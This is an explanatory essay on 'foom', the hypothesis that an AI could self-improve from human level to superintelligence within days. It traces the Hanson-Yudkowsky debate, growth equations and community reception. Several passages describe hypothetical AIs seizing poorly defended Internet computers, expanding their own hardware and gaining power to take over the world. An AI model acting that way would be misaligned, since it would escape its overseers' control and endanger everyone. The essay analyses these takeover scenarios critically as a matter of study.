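# Foom: the idea that AI could pass from human level to superintelligence within a day

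## What foom means and how fast it was said to be

Foom is a scenario in which one AI project's system improves itself so fast that it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks. In the fastest version, this takes less than a day. The idea is older than the name, which comes from a debate that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held on a blog in late 2008. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

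Yudkowsky liked to describe the scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small programming team, much like other AI teams, adds some deep insights of its own to published work and builds a program clever enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the program a better programmer, so it can improve itself again. Before long it can produce technology that would have taken humanity decades to develop, and nobody else has anything to match it.

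Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of thinking tasks people can do. Minimal AGI is the weakest system that counts as AGI, about as able as a typical person at typical thinking tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is measured in calendar time. A foom, or hard takeoff, is a takeoff that is both fast (hours to weeks) and local (inside one project). Neither a two-week speedup of the whole world economy nor a single company's twenty-year climb to dominance would be a foom, because the first would not be local and the second would not be fast.

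Recursive self-improvement means an AI improving the abilities it uses to improve itself. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memories, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better mind. Human progress mostly lacks this loop. People improve by handing down knowledge and infrastructure, as the Alignment Forum's entry on *recursive self improvement* explains, but they have not learned to modify their brains. Some writers use the term more loosely. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord includes cases where humans still do almost all of the improving.

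### The idea before 2008

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now covers any sharp acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, however long it takes. In the passage that later writers usually quote, Good wrote that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but he did not say how long the explosion would last.

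The idea that the change could be very fast began with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and expected the change that followed to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He wrote that it might come "in the blink of an eye", and cited Greg Bear's fiction for changes within hours. He also asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and answered that he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind. These were loose remarks about how abrupt the change might feel, and Vinge did not derive them from anything.

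Yudkowsky's earliest figure was much longer, and it did come from a calculation. In November 1996, Hanson suggested on a mailing list that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each further step. Yudkowsky answered in a message titled *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. Computing power, he wrote, doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling after human equivalence therefore takes two calendar years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total is

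2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at which point computing power goes to infinity.

Nothing physical goes to infinity, and the sum leaves out the time it takes to build a chip factory. But the arithmetic shows that the length of a takeoff depends on when the clock starts, which matters for every later figure. After eleven doublings, the researchers think about 2,000 times as fast as people do, and roughly seventeen hours of the four years remain. The same curve therefore gives a takeoff of four years if the clock starts at human equivalence, but less than a day if it starts at the eleventh doubling.

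Over the next few years Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI", a program built from the start to understand and rewrite itself. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to a text Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. By 2008 Yudkowsky had turned against the earlier style of reasoning. He quoted his 1996 question about what happens when computers do the research on computing power and called it "horrifyingly naive". He still held that the future contains a feedback loop that the past did not.

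In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" (a little over four days) and comes without obvious precursors. For the soft takeoff, he cited forecasting books by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, as well as a novel. For the hard takeoff, he cited only Bear's story "Blood Music", although he considered such a takeoff plausible and perhaps even likely.

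### The debate and the word

Hanson and Yudkowsky were co-bloggers on Overcoming Bias. They first argued there briefly in June 2008, and the main debate began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers to imagine a company whose tools improve one another until it can "take over the world". The debate ran until the middle of December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. On 18 November Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky would put it at over 10%.

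"Foom" is a sound effect, something like a muffled explosion. Yudkowsky usually wrote it in capitals, but it is not an acronym. Hanson used it in the title of "AI Go Foom", the post in which he tried to state Yudkowsky's argument. The book dates this post 10 November, which cannot be right, because the post opens by quoting Hanson's post of the 18th. Hanson also used the word for computer copies of human brains, in a post called "Emulations Go Foom", and Yudkowsky also applied it to the origin of life.

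Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* gives the date as 29 June, which was a Wednesday, while a wiki page of the same title by Dai and Crowley gives it as Wednesday 30 June. The audience had to decide whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger part of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. This motion fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his claim and Hanson to the "local" part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the book in 2013, with a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a new technical report by Yudkowsky.

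### The speeds on record

Yudkowsky gave his clearest statement on 1 December 2008, in the post "Recursive Self-Improvement". He expected a fast, local increase in capability at some point in the development of AI, and defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". When Hanson restated the claim, he gave the time as days and then as a week. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by speed in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and writers on the subject still use them.

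| Source | What the time covers | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, November 1996 | Human-equivalent computer researchers to unlimited computing power | Four years |
| Vinge, 2005 | A hard takeoff | Perhaps under 100 hours |
| Hanson, "AI Go Foom", November 2008 | Below human intelligence to able to take over the world | "A few days" |
| Yudkowsky, "Recursive Self-Improvement", 1 December 2008 | The jump in capability | "Weeks or hours" |
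| Hanson, "What Core Argument?", 10 December 2008 | "Unimportant" to able to take over the world | "Roughly a week" |
| Yudkowsky, "What I Think, If Not Why", 11 December 2008 | The slowest foom he mentioned as enough for his argument | Two years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast takeoff | Minutes to days |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Moderate takeoff | Months to years |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Slow takeoff | Decades or more |

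The two entries from Hanson are an opponent's paraphrases, and Yudkowsky disputed the second. Hanson had guessed that going from unimportant to all-powerful meant growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. Over a week, that is about one doubling every three hours. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that this "doesn't sound right" except for the tail end, after the AI has nanotechnology (the ability to build machinery at the scale of molecules). He instead proposed some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach nanotechnology, and more after that.

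Yudkowsky gave the two-year figure the next day, in a list of positions he deliberately left unargued. He still thought a foom would be fast by human standards if it happened at all, because human units of time have little relevance to how a computer runs. A processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered that range a narrow window for a takeoff to fall within. But he added that the core argument did not require a foom to take only a week, and would hold equally well if it took two years, or about 10¹⁷ steps. In Bostrom's terms, a two-year foom is a moderate takeoff, and a foom of several weeks falls in the gap between moderate and fast.

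"Within a single day" fairly describes the short end of the claim, but not the whole range. Yudkowsky wrote "hours" and "weeks" in the same phrase, and ten days later he said that little depended on either. His own example would take longer than a day. The AI in "Recursive Self-Improvement" might get its nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the Internet, with a seventy-two-hour turnaround, and it would have to wait for them however fast it could think.

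### Where the clock starts

Much of the variation in these figures comes from where people start measuring. Scott Alexander, summarising Yudkowsky's view in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), wrote that the whole process would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point.

The shortest estimates are counted from when an AI can do AI research. In his 2 December 2008 post "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "the real FOOM" once the system was smart enough to do AI theory, by which he meant the work of a human researcher who could rewrite the field's standard textbook. He allowed that the runaway might begin earlier, at a more primitive level, and nine days later he called the textbook-writing stage an upper bound that the AI would probably not need to reach. Still, "weeks or hours" most naturally describes the time after an AI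 can do this research.

Starting from minimal AGI gives a longer time, unless the two starting points coincide. Yudkowsky thought they nearly would. He wrote that the ability to do AI theory ought to appear at around the time a system could handle roughly what humans handle, though he did not fully trust this intuition. But a typical person cannot do AI research, and a system could match typical people for years before it matched researchers. The takeoff, counted from human level, would then last years even if its final stage took a few hours. Yudkowsky himself described a path of this sort, in which programmers push a system smoothly up to average human ability because it cannot yet improve its own workings. He thought this less likely than a runaway but did not rule it out.

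The third possible starting point is an AI that no one yet finds impressive. This gives the most dramatic version of the story, in which an obscure program comes to rule the world within a week. Hanson measured from this point when he wrote of a system growing from "unimportant" within roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that "some number of years" of work, much of it done by people, would come before the critical point. An outsider who had heard nothing of that work might think the whole change took a week, but the project's staff would have watched most of it happen.

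## The argument for foom as Yudkowsky made it in 2008

Yudkowsky made his case in a series of posts that ran from "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" on 24 November 2008 to "What I Think, If Not Why" on 11 December. Hanson and Yudkowsky print them in order, and many continue from an earlier post. His central claim was that recursive self-improvement would either die out or proceed faster than people could follow. He also gave several other reasons to expect a sudden jump, and thought that one of them alone might be enough.

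### The closed loop

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky starts with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends every payment has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total, y, grows in a straight line:

y = mt,

where t is the time and m is the yearly payment. An owner who buys more bonds with each payment gets a different curve, because the holding grows faster the larger it is:

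dy/dt = my, which gives y = eᵐᵗ if y starts at 1.

Here m is the interest rate. In a later post, "Sustained Strong Recursion", Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests four-fifths of the interest. The holding then grows by 4% a year and doubles in about eighteen years. In general, closing a loop means replacing y = f(t), where something outside the process drives it steadily, with dy/dt = f(y), where the process drives its own growth.

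Yudkowsky thought that human progress lacked the most important connection, one from the products of thought back to the brain. Evolution produced the brain, brains produced science, and scientists and engineers use science to design bridges and chess programs. But a finished chess program doesn't change the brain of its programmer, or an AI that writes one. If the AI's task is to redesign the algorithms it thinks with, though, it does its later thinking with the redesigned algorithms.

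One reader, Tim Tyler, objected that Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the computing power of chips) is already recursive, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered that one could test this by giving the system a windfall and seeing whether it sped up. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received sealed computers from ten years in the future, chips might double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because computing power was not the engineers' main constraint.

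Now suppose that the engineers are whole brain emulations (computer copies of particular human brains) running on the chips they design. Chips six doublings ahead would make them work 2⁶ = 64 times as fast. With ordinary engineers, computing speed grows as eᵗ. With emulated ones, the equation becomes

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t),

where y is the research time the engineers have experienced and C is a fixed date. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. If chips double every eighteen months of research time, that date comes after about twenty-six months. This is the continuous form of the sum that Yudkowsky wrote down in 1996, and in 2008 he considered it unrealistic, because it deals only with faster minds and leaves out better ones. He used it to show how strongly a closed loop bends a curve. Obstacles shrink too. If chip progress stalls for ten years of research time while the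 engineers run 64 times as fast as people, the stall lasts 57 days on the calendar.

Most tools create a much weaker feedback loop. The inventor Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse, hoped to use computers to make people better at building computers. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a group creates only 1% of the technology it uses, a 50% rise in its productivity gains it only 0.5%, since the other 99% still arrives from outside at the old pace. Most of the hard thinking also happens in the inventor's head, and a better word processor doesn't improve that thinking.

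### Why it should die away or explode

A program can improve itself without improving much. Yudkowsky's simplest case is an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it rewrites itself and becomes 20% faster, and the extra speed from each pass lets it find a further gain a fifth as large, the total gain reaches 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, got further. It worked with rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and changing rules, and it became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then it stopped finding improvements, even though Lenat helped it weed out the bad ones. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics.

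Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how sharp the line between success and failure can be. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite into a pile. Moving a control rod by twelve inches took the pile past the threshold at which each splitting atom caused, on average, more than one other atom to split. The average was 1.0006, and the intensity of the reaction doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, rising about 16,000-fold. Had the average been 0.9994, one split atom would have set off a chain of about 1,700 splits before the reaction died out.

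Yudkowsky combined this threshold with an argument from history. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, and in his reading they improved at a steady or rising rate. Brains then stayed roughly the same while technology grew exponentially or faster. He argued that if an AI could use technology to improve its own intelligence, growth should be faster still, unless improvements quickly stopped producing further improvements. For progress to stay at a pace people would find moderate, returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate all the way up, which he compared to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole.

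Yudkowsky admitted two loopholes. All the curves might change just beyond the observed range, or deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. He found both contrived, but the second is quite natural, since a designer who can see which improvements are easy will make those first. In "Hard Takeoff" he asked why the easy ones should run out at human level instead of far above it. That is a good answer to someone who expects a ceiling near human ability, but a weaker one to someone who expects each step to take more work than the last.

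How narrow the keyhole is depends on the equation. A simple family of curves to try is

dy/dt = yᵏ,

where y is ability, starting at 1, and k measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Let ability grow at first by one starting unit a year.

| k | Time to 10 times | Time to 1,000 times | Time to 1,000,000 times | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 61 years | 1,998 years | Grows for ever, at a falling percentage rate |
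| 0.9 | 2.6 years | 10 years | 30 years | Grows for ever, at a falling percentage rate |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 2.1 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | Infinite after 10 years |
| 2 | 0.9 years | Just under 1 year | Just under 1 year | Infinite after 1 year |

None of these curves flatlines, even with k at 0.5. Yudkowsky told Hanson in a comment that when returns are "sublinear" the closed loop will be slower than the original process, and gave the logarithm as one example. Taken literally, the mathematics gives the opposite result. A process that follows dy/dt = ln y, starting at y = 3, keeps accelerating and reaches 1,000 in about 175 units of time, while ln t takes e¹⁰⁰⁰ units. A loop flatlines only if its opportunities for improvement run out, as the compiler's do.

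The timing also doesn't change dramatically as k passes 1. Ability takes ten years to grow a thousandfold when k is 0.9 and five years when k is 1.1, so on this measure the keyhole is wide. The curves separate later. When k is 2, the whole rise takes a year, and all growth beyond the thousandfold mark happens in the last nine hours. This is the best mathematical case for a takeoff of less than a day, but it works only if the takeoff is timed from very near the end. Yudkowsky's own examples of closed loops, dy/dt = y² and dy/dt = eʸ, are of this steep kind.

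The uranium pile also shows that a process can pass the threshold for sustaining itself without moving fast. Fermi's reaction was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. Had it reached the same average of 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky used this comparison to warn that people might have no time to react. But a self-sustaining AI could also improve slowly if each round of improvement had to wait for an experiment or a new chip factory. In a later analysis for Forethought, Ord showed that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the time each round takes quickly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth can still be faster than exponential.

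### Other routes to a sudden jump

"Hard Takeoff" describes an AGI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that it would need another fifty years just to make the changes it has already planned. Then it takes over the poorly defended computers on the Internet, or rents computing power and finds work so profitable that half of that power earns enough to rent all of it. Evolution needed about five million years to make the brains of human ancestors five times as large, but Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

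More hardware does not bring a matching gain in speed. He suggested that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI improve itself only 10 times as fast. At that rate, fifty years of progress would take five, while fitting it into a day would require a speedup of about 18,000 times. But adding uranium to a pile gives each neutron more atoms to hit, even though each atom splits as before. Similarly, every later improvement to the AI's code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware and so do more to produce the next one. The takeover could therefore push a stalled loop past its threshold if the loop was already close enough, which the example leaves open.

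Yudkowsky believed there was a large hardware overhang, meaning computing power that already exists but that no one yet knows how to use for thinking. Neurons fire perhaps 100 or 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second must take fewer than about a hundred steps in sequence. Processors in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. He suspected that much of the brain's parallelism only made up for its slowness, and that a medium-sized cluster with the right software could think much faster than a person. In one comment he guessed that a desktop computer might be enough for a mind roughly comparable to a human one, but said he had no real numbers behind this. If he was right, the first working design would go from useless to very fast without any new chips.

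A reader disputed the part about parallelism, writing that the brain has billions of small processors working at once and that a high clock speed cannot simply replace them. The size of the overhang therefore depends on how much computation thinking takes, which nobody in the exchange could measure.

Yudkowsky most expected a jump when an AI became able to do AI theory. Until then, it might rewrite parts of its own code, but people would still supply the ideas about how minds should work, and only as fast as people can think of them. An AI able to rewrite the standard AI textbook would no longer need anyone else at any stage of its own design. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because work that waits for people cannot go much faster than they do. But an AI could take over the stages one at a time over several years, and its dependence on people would then end gradually rather than in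 a single day.

Yudkowsky expected some jumps to come from what he called cascades, in which one discovery leads to another. Farming, for example, led to trade and debt records, and these led to writing, which did more for the growth of knowledge than the extra food did. He also expected surprises he called "magic". People in the nineteenth century could imagine gigantic engines but hardly nanotechnology, and a mind smarter than its makers should likewise find shortcuts they had missed. The possibility of such surprises is a fair reason to be uncertain about how an AI would improve itself, but it doesn't help us judge whether the rise to superintelligence would take a day or two years.

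Yudkowsky also had to explain why the takeoff would happen inside one project. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he observed that AI programmers shared raw data and a few general algorithms, but hardly anyone took what one program had learned and used it in another, because each program stored its knowledge in its own form. Improvements to one AI's code would be just as hard to move to an AI of a different design, and no one could install them in a human brain. AIs able to overcome this problem would already understand AI theory, so the takeoff should have started before they could trade improvements. His argument relied on the state of the field in 2008, which critics argued would change.

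The same post lists things that should not happen if he was right. A self-improving AI should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart person and then stop. If an AI mostly does not modify itself, its programmers should not be able to raise its ability smoothly through human level to somewhat beyond that of a very smart person without an intelligence explosion.

### The arithmetic of processor steps

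None of this gives a length of time. To get one, Yudkowsky counted how many steps a processor running at 2 GHz, or two billion cycles a second, can take one after another.

| Time | Seconds | Steps at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 86,400 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| One week | 604,800 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Two years | 6.3 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| One century | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ |

He rounded the last figure up to 10¹⁹. In "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.", he argued that the range from a week to a century is so narrow that a takeoff would probably take either less than a week or more than a century, and that if it took more than a century, some faster AI would overtake it.

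Yudkowsky called this kind of reasoning an antiprediction. He gave the example of a man in a news story who said his chance of winning the lottery was fifty-fifty, since either he would win or he wouldn't. To someone who thinks that way, "You won't win" sounds like a bold forecast, but it only reflects the millions of other possible combinations. Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake about time. They treat weeks, years and decades as the natural range because they live on those timescales, but a computer need not operate on them.

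The calculation shows that a fast processor could do a great deal of sequential work in a week. To turn that into a forecast of how long a takeoff would last, one has to assume that each power of ten in duration is about equally likely, and the result then depends on the shortest and longest durations allowed. If a takeoff could last anywhere from one second to the present age of the universe, the range from a week to a century gets about 21% of the probability. If it could last anywhere from a day to a thousand years, the same range gets 67%.

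The argument also requires that human timescales no longer limit progress. They still would if people did some of the work, or if the AI had to wait for a laboratory or a factory. Each processor step also does very little work. Suppose that a takeoff means twenty-four doublings of ability, an increase of about 17 million times. To finish in a day, the AI must double its ability every hour, using about 7 × 10¹² sequential steps per doubling. To finish in two years, it must double its ability every month, using about 5 × 10¹⁵ steps per doubling. Clock speed alone is not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

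Yudkowsky called the calculation "a pretty naive version" of the point, and two days later, in "What I Think, If Not Why", he allowed that a two-year foom would serve his argument just as well. Two years is close to the middle of the range he had just called a narrow target. His main argument therefore depends on a loop that sustains itself inside one project and keeps that project ahead of everyone else, not on the step count. That argument could still hold if takeoff lasted hundreds of days, although Hanson replied at once that two years might give the world time to destroy the AI.

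### What readers objected to

Phil Goetz, who commented on many of the posts, challenged the weakest point in the argument. Yudkowsky had written in "Hard Takeoff" that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the path of a takeoff quantitatively, because real progress would include too many jumps and bottlenecks. Goetz replied that, in that case, Yudkowsky could not say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months.

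Yudkowsky answered that these were different problems. It is hard to predict the exact path of the asteroid Apophis, but one can still estimate the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he could say that an AI's speed would probably fall outside the range that feels normal to people, without saying how far outside.

The principle is right, but the chance of hitting a keyhole depends on how the possible paths are distributed as well as on the keyhole's width. Astronomers can work out that distribution from the laws of motion. Yudkowsky had no such laws for self-improving AI, and the power-law curves above show how much the width of the keyhole depends on which equation one picks. Goetz accepted that a lower bound on the growth curve could be enough, without a full forecast, but the posts do not supply one.

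Another commenter attacked the equation itself. In dy/dt = my, the number m can take any value, so there is no special keyhole value and no line between fast and slow. Why not estimate m? For plain exponential growth this is correct:

| m, per year | Ability doubles every | Ability grows 1,000 times in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 17 years | 170 years |
| 0.69 | Year | 10 years |
| 8.3 | Month | 10 months |
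| 253 | Day | 10 days |

Between any two rows there are other values, none of them special. Yudkowsky could reply that he expected a self-improving AI's growth to be steeper than exponential. But steeper curves also have a constant. If ability grows half as fast at the start, every time in the table for yᵏ doubles. Yudkowsky argued at length about the shape of the curve, which determines whether growth runs away, but he never estimated the constant, which determines whether that takes days or decades.

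Goetz also gave a reason to expect a wider keyhole. He wrote that when someone keeps studying the same subject, the returns grow only as the logarithm of the effort. Chip makers had kept Moore's Law going by spending exponentially more money. An AI that studied only its own improvement might face the same problem. He added that the choice between flatlining and exploding looks convincing only if nothing in the process acts as a brake.

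Yudkowsky asked him to name one, apart from a law of diminishing returns that history had nearly ruled out. He thought the brakes on human growth, such as bureaucracy and conflicting incentives, come from human failings, and that an AI would get rid of them. This argument works for bureaucracy but not for the chips, where spending rose along with the results. Exponential progress can hide falling returns if people put in exponentially more effort, and Yudkowsky's history mostly tracked output. He did allow that a larger population might have played a part.

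Hanson complained to Yudkowsky that the model was extremely stark and left out items found in even the simplest standard growth models. He added that some loops in which each factor encourages the next do not accelerate at all.

In the LessWrong discussion *why ai may not foom*, one writer argued that software can only become so efficient. A program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency twice, after which only better hardware will help. That limits an AI that does the same computation faster, as a compiler does. The argument is weaker for an AI that finds a different way to think, since nobody knows how far the best possible mind is from a human one. A commenter in the same discussion called it "horrifically bad" to use schematic differential equations as if they meant something. Yudkowsky had come close to agreeing in 2008, when he wrote that solving such equations would not give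 anything like a description of a self-improving AI.

### The 2013 report

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the argument into an open research question. If a mind invests effort in larger brains, faster brains or better designs, how much extra thinking does it get back to invest again? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that researchers write down exact return curves for each position, then check which curves past events rule out.

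The report sets out three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round returns only the logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts in a million units gets back about 13.8, and reinvesting those raises the next result by roughly 0.00001. Even copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would hardly be worth making, because millions of them would achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky associated this view with Hanson and put the doubling time at between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI rewrites its software or obtains far more hardware, and each improvement leads to further ones before anyone needs to build a new chip factory.

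In 2008, Yudkowsky had thought that an AI would almost certainly not improve at a moderate rate. By 2013, he treated moderate growth as one of three positions and cited evidence for it. The world economy had grown only roughly exponentially for decades, even though many intelligent people were reinvesting their gains. He still argued for an intelligence explosion, mainly from evolution and from the fact that people cannot rebuild their own brains, but he listed evidence on more than one side. For example, chess programs need exponentially more computing power for each equal rise in rating, but their algorithms had recently improved much faster than their hardware.

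He also limited the theory to how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as possible and met only the obstacles that already exist, leaving aside AIs that choose to go slowly and governments that stop them. The result would be an upper limit on speed rather than a forecast. Yudkowsky did not expect it to include a precise date or duration, and his short statement of the thesis no longer mentions weeks or hours. He wrote that an AI could grow "on a timescale that seems fast relative to human experience".

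## Why the idea was popular from 2008 to 2010, and with whom

Foom was popular in a small, mostly online community around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. People there knew the idea well and took it seriously. Few people elsewhere had heard of it, and many of the computer scientists who had were doubtful.

### The community

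The institute dates from 2000, and Yudkowsky was the main force behind it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It still had only a handful of research fellows in 2011. From 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew hundreds of people. Those who attended did not necessarily believe in foom, since the speakers included Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts Vinge had classed as soft takeoff.

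Scott Alexander recalled in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of blog readers watched the 2008 debate. He was one of them, having discovered the community only a few months earlier. In early 2009 LessWrong opened as a site where readers could write their own posts and vote on other people's, and Yudkowsky's essays moved there.

LessWrong's own surveys are the best guide to how many people took part. In 2011, 1,090 people answered, over six times as many as in 2009, and 89% of them were men. Only 519 reported a positive score from votes on their posts and comments. About 1,200 people answered in 2012, but more than half had not answered the year before. The site therefore probably had hundreds of regular contributors in 2009 and 2010, and a few thousand more readers.

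Few other people paid attention to the debate. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström ranked Hanson and Yudkowsky among the most important thinkers of the time and regretted that they were almost entirely ignored in mainstream discussion.

### How many of them believed it

Nobody seems to have counted how many people believed in foom from 2008 to 2010. LessWrong's surveys included a question about when the Singularity would come, and the median answer was 2067 in 2009 and 2080 in 2011, but they do not appear to have included one about how fast it would be. The futurist Bruce Klein also asked only about dates in an informal survey in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, about half of his 888 respondents thought AI would surpass human intelligence before 2050. Someone who answered "2045" might have expected the takeoff to last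 an afternoon or thirty years. The evidence that foom was popular therefore comes from what people wrote at the time and what they remembered later.

The clearest statement from the period is the abstract of *The Intelligence Explosion*, written around 2010 by Anna Salamon of the institute and Nick Bostrom of Oxford. They argued that the range of scenarios without a "fairly rapid" takeoff looked comparatively small, although too large to ignore. Two of their four reasons, the speed of computers and recursive self-improvement, were also Yudkowsky's. The other two were that making more AIs only requires copying the first one, and that developers can edit and test variants quickly.

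This is good evidence that people at the institute expected a rapid takeoff, but weaker evidence that they expected foom. Salamon and Bostrom did not specify how fast "fairly rapid" was. They compared it with present-day technology, which takes years or decades to improve, and a takeoff of several months would be rapid by that standard. They also did not argue that the takeoff had to happen inside a single project.

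A talk by Shane Legg is another piece of evidence from the time. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian branch, and in 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. On 31 October 2009 he spoke to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London. The organiser's report, Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes the last of his 43 slides, which set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. It made three assumptions:

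- Desktop computers able to do a petaflop (10¹⁵ calculations a second) would be widely available.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and reproduce deep belief networks, a kind of layered neural network.
- Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain, and that some would have results promising enough to get time on the supercomputers of the day, which would run at an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The problem, he thought, was that there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", a way to keep an AI safe however intelligent it became. Wood added that superintelligence might suddenly appear when someone moved an almost human-level program from a petaflop machine to an exaflop one.

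The scenario is as sudden as foom but has little else in common with it. Many groups are in the race, and the jump comes from a computer a thousand times as powerful, not from a program rewriting itself. Legg made a similar point in a 2011 interview. He thought the people who understood a human-level AGI would probably be the ones to scale it up well beyond human ability, and that it would then be likely to improve itself. He said this last stage "could be very fast, could be impossible".

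Alexander wrote in 2022 that the 2008 debate had the status of the Scopes Trial among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. He remembered that Hanson's ideas had seemed a bit weird even then. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recalled that "a decade or two ago" it was pretty common to discuss a small team's system going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

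These are memories of what people talked about, which may not be what most of them believed. In the comments under "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky's post of December 2008, one reader thought that most of the people there agreed a foom was possible, and asked only that they consider other possibilities too. Another considered foom the most important thing to think about even if the idea was wrong. The community took foom seriously and discussed it often, but there is no good evidence that most of its members expected it to happen, let alone within a day.

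### Why it appealed to them

Judging by what people wrote at the time, the main reason for the idea's popularity was the belief that AI needed new ideas and that computing power was already sufficient or soon would be. Salamon and Bostrom wrote that most AI researchers suspected the bottleneck was software. A software bottleneck would leave a hardware overhang of the kind Yudkowsky had described.

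Yudkowsky acted on the belief that ideas were what AI lacked and that a small team could supply them. Abram Demski, who later became a doctoral student in computer science, described a phone call with him from around 2008 or 2009. Demski was looking for a single correct logic that could serve as a foundation for all reasoning, and Yudkowsky asked whether he would publish it if he found it. When Demski said yes, Yudkowsky decided that they could not work together because the risk was too high. Yudkowsky said that with the correct logic, it might take only a year to build an AI able to raise itself to superhuman intelligence.

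Foom also made the institute's work urgent. If takeoff is slow, as Alexander explained, people can test AIs slightly below human level and bring in governments when trouble appears. If it is fast, people have to work out how to give an AI safe goals beforehand, without trial and error. Whoever builds the first AI in a fast takeoff also has complete control over the outcome, so a few careful people could do everything right without lobbying anyone.

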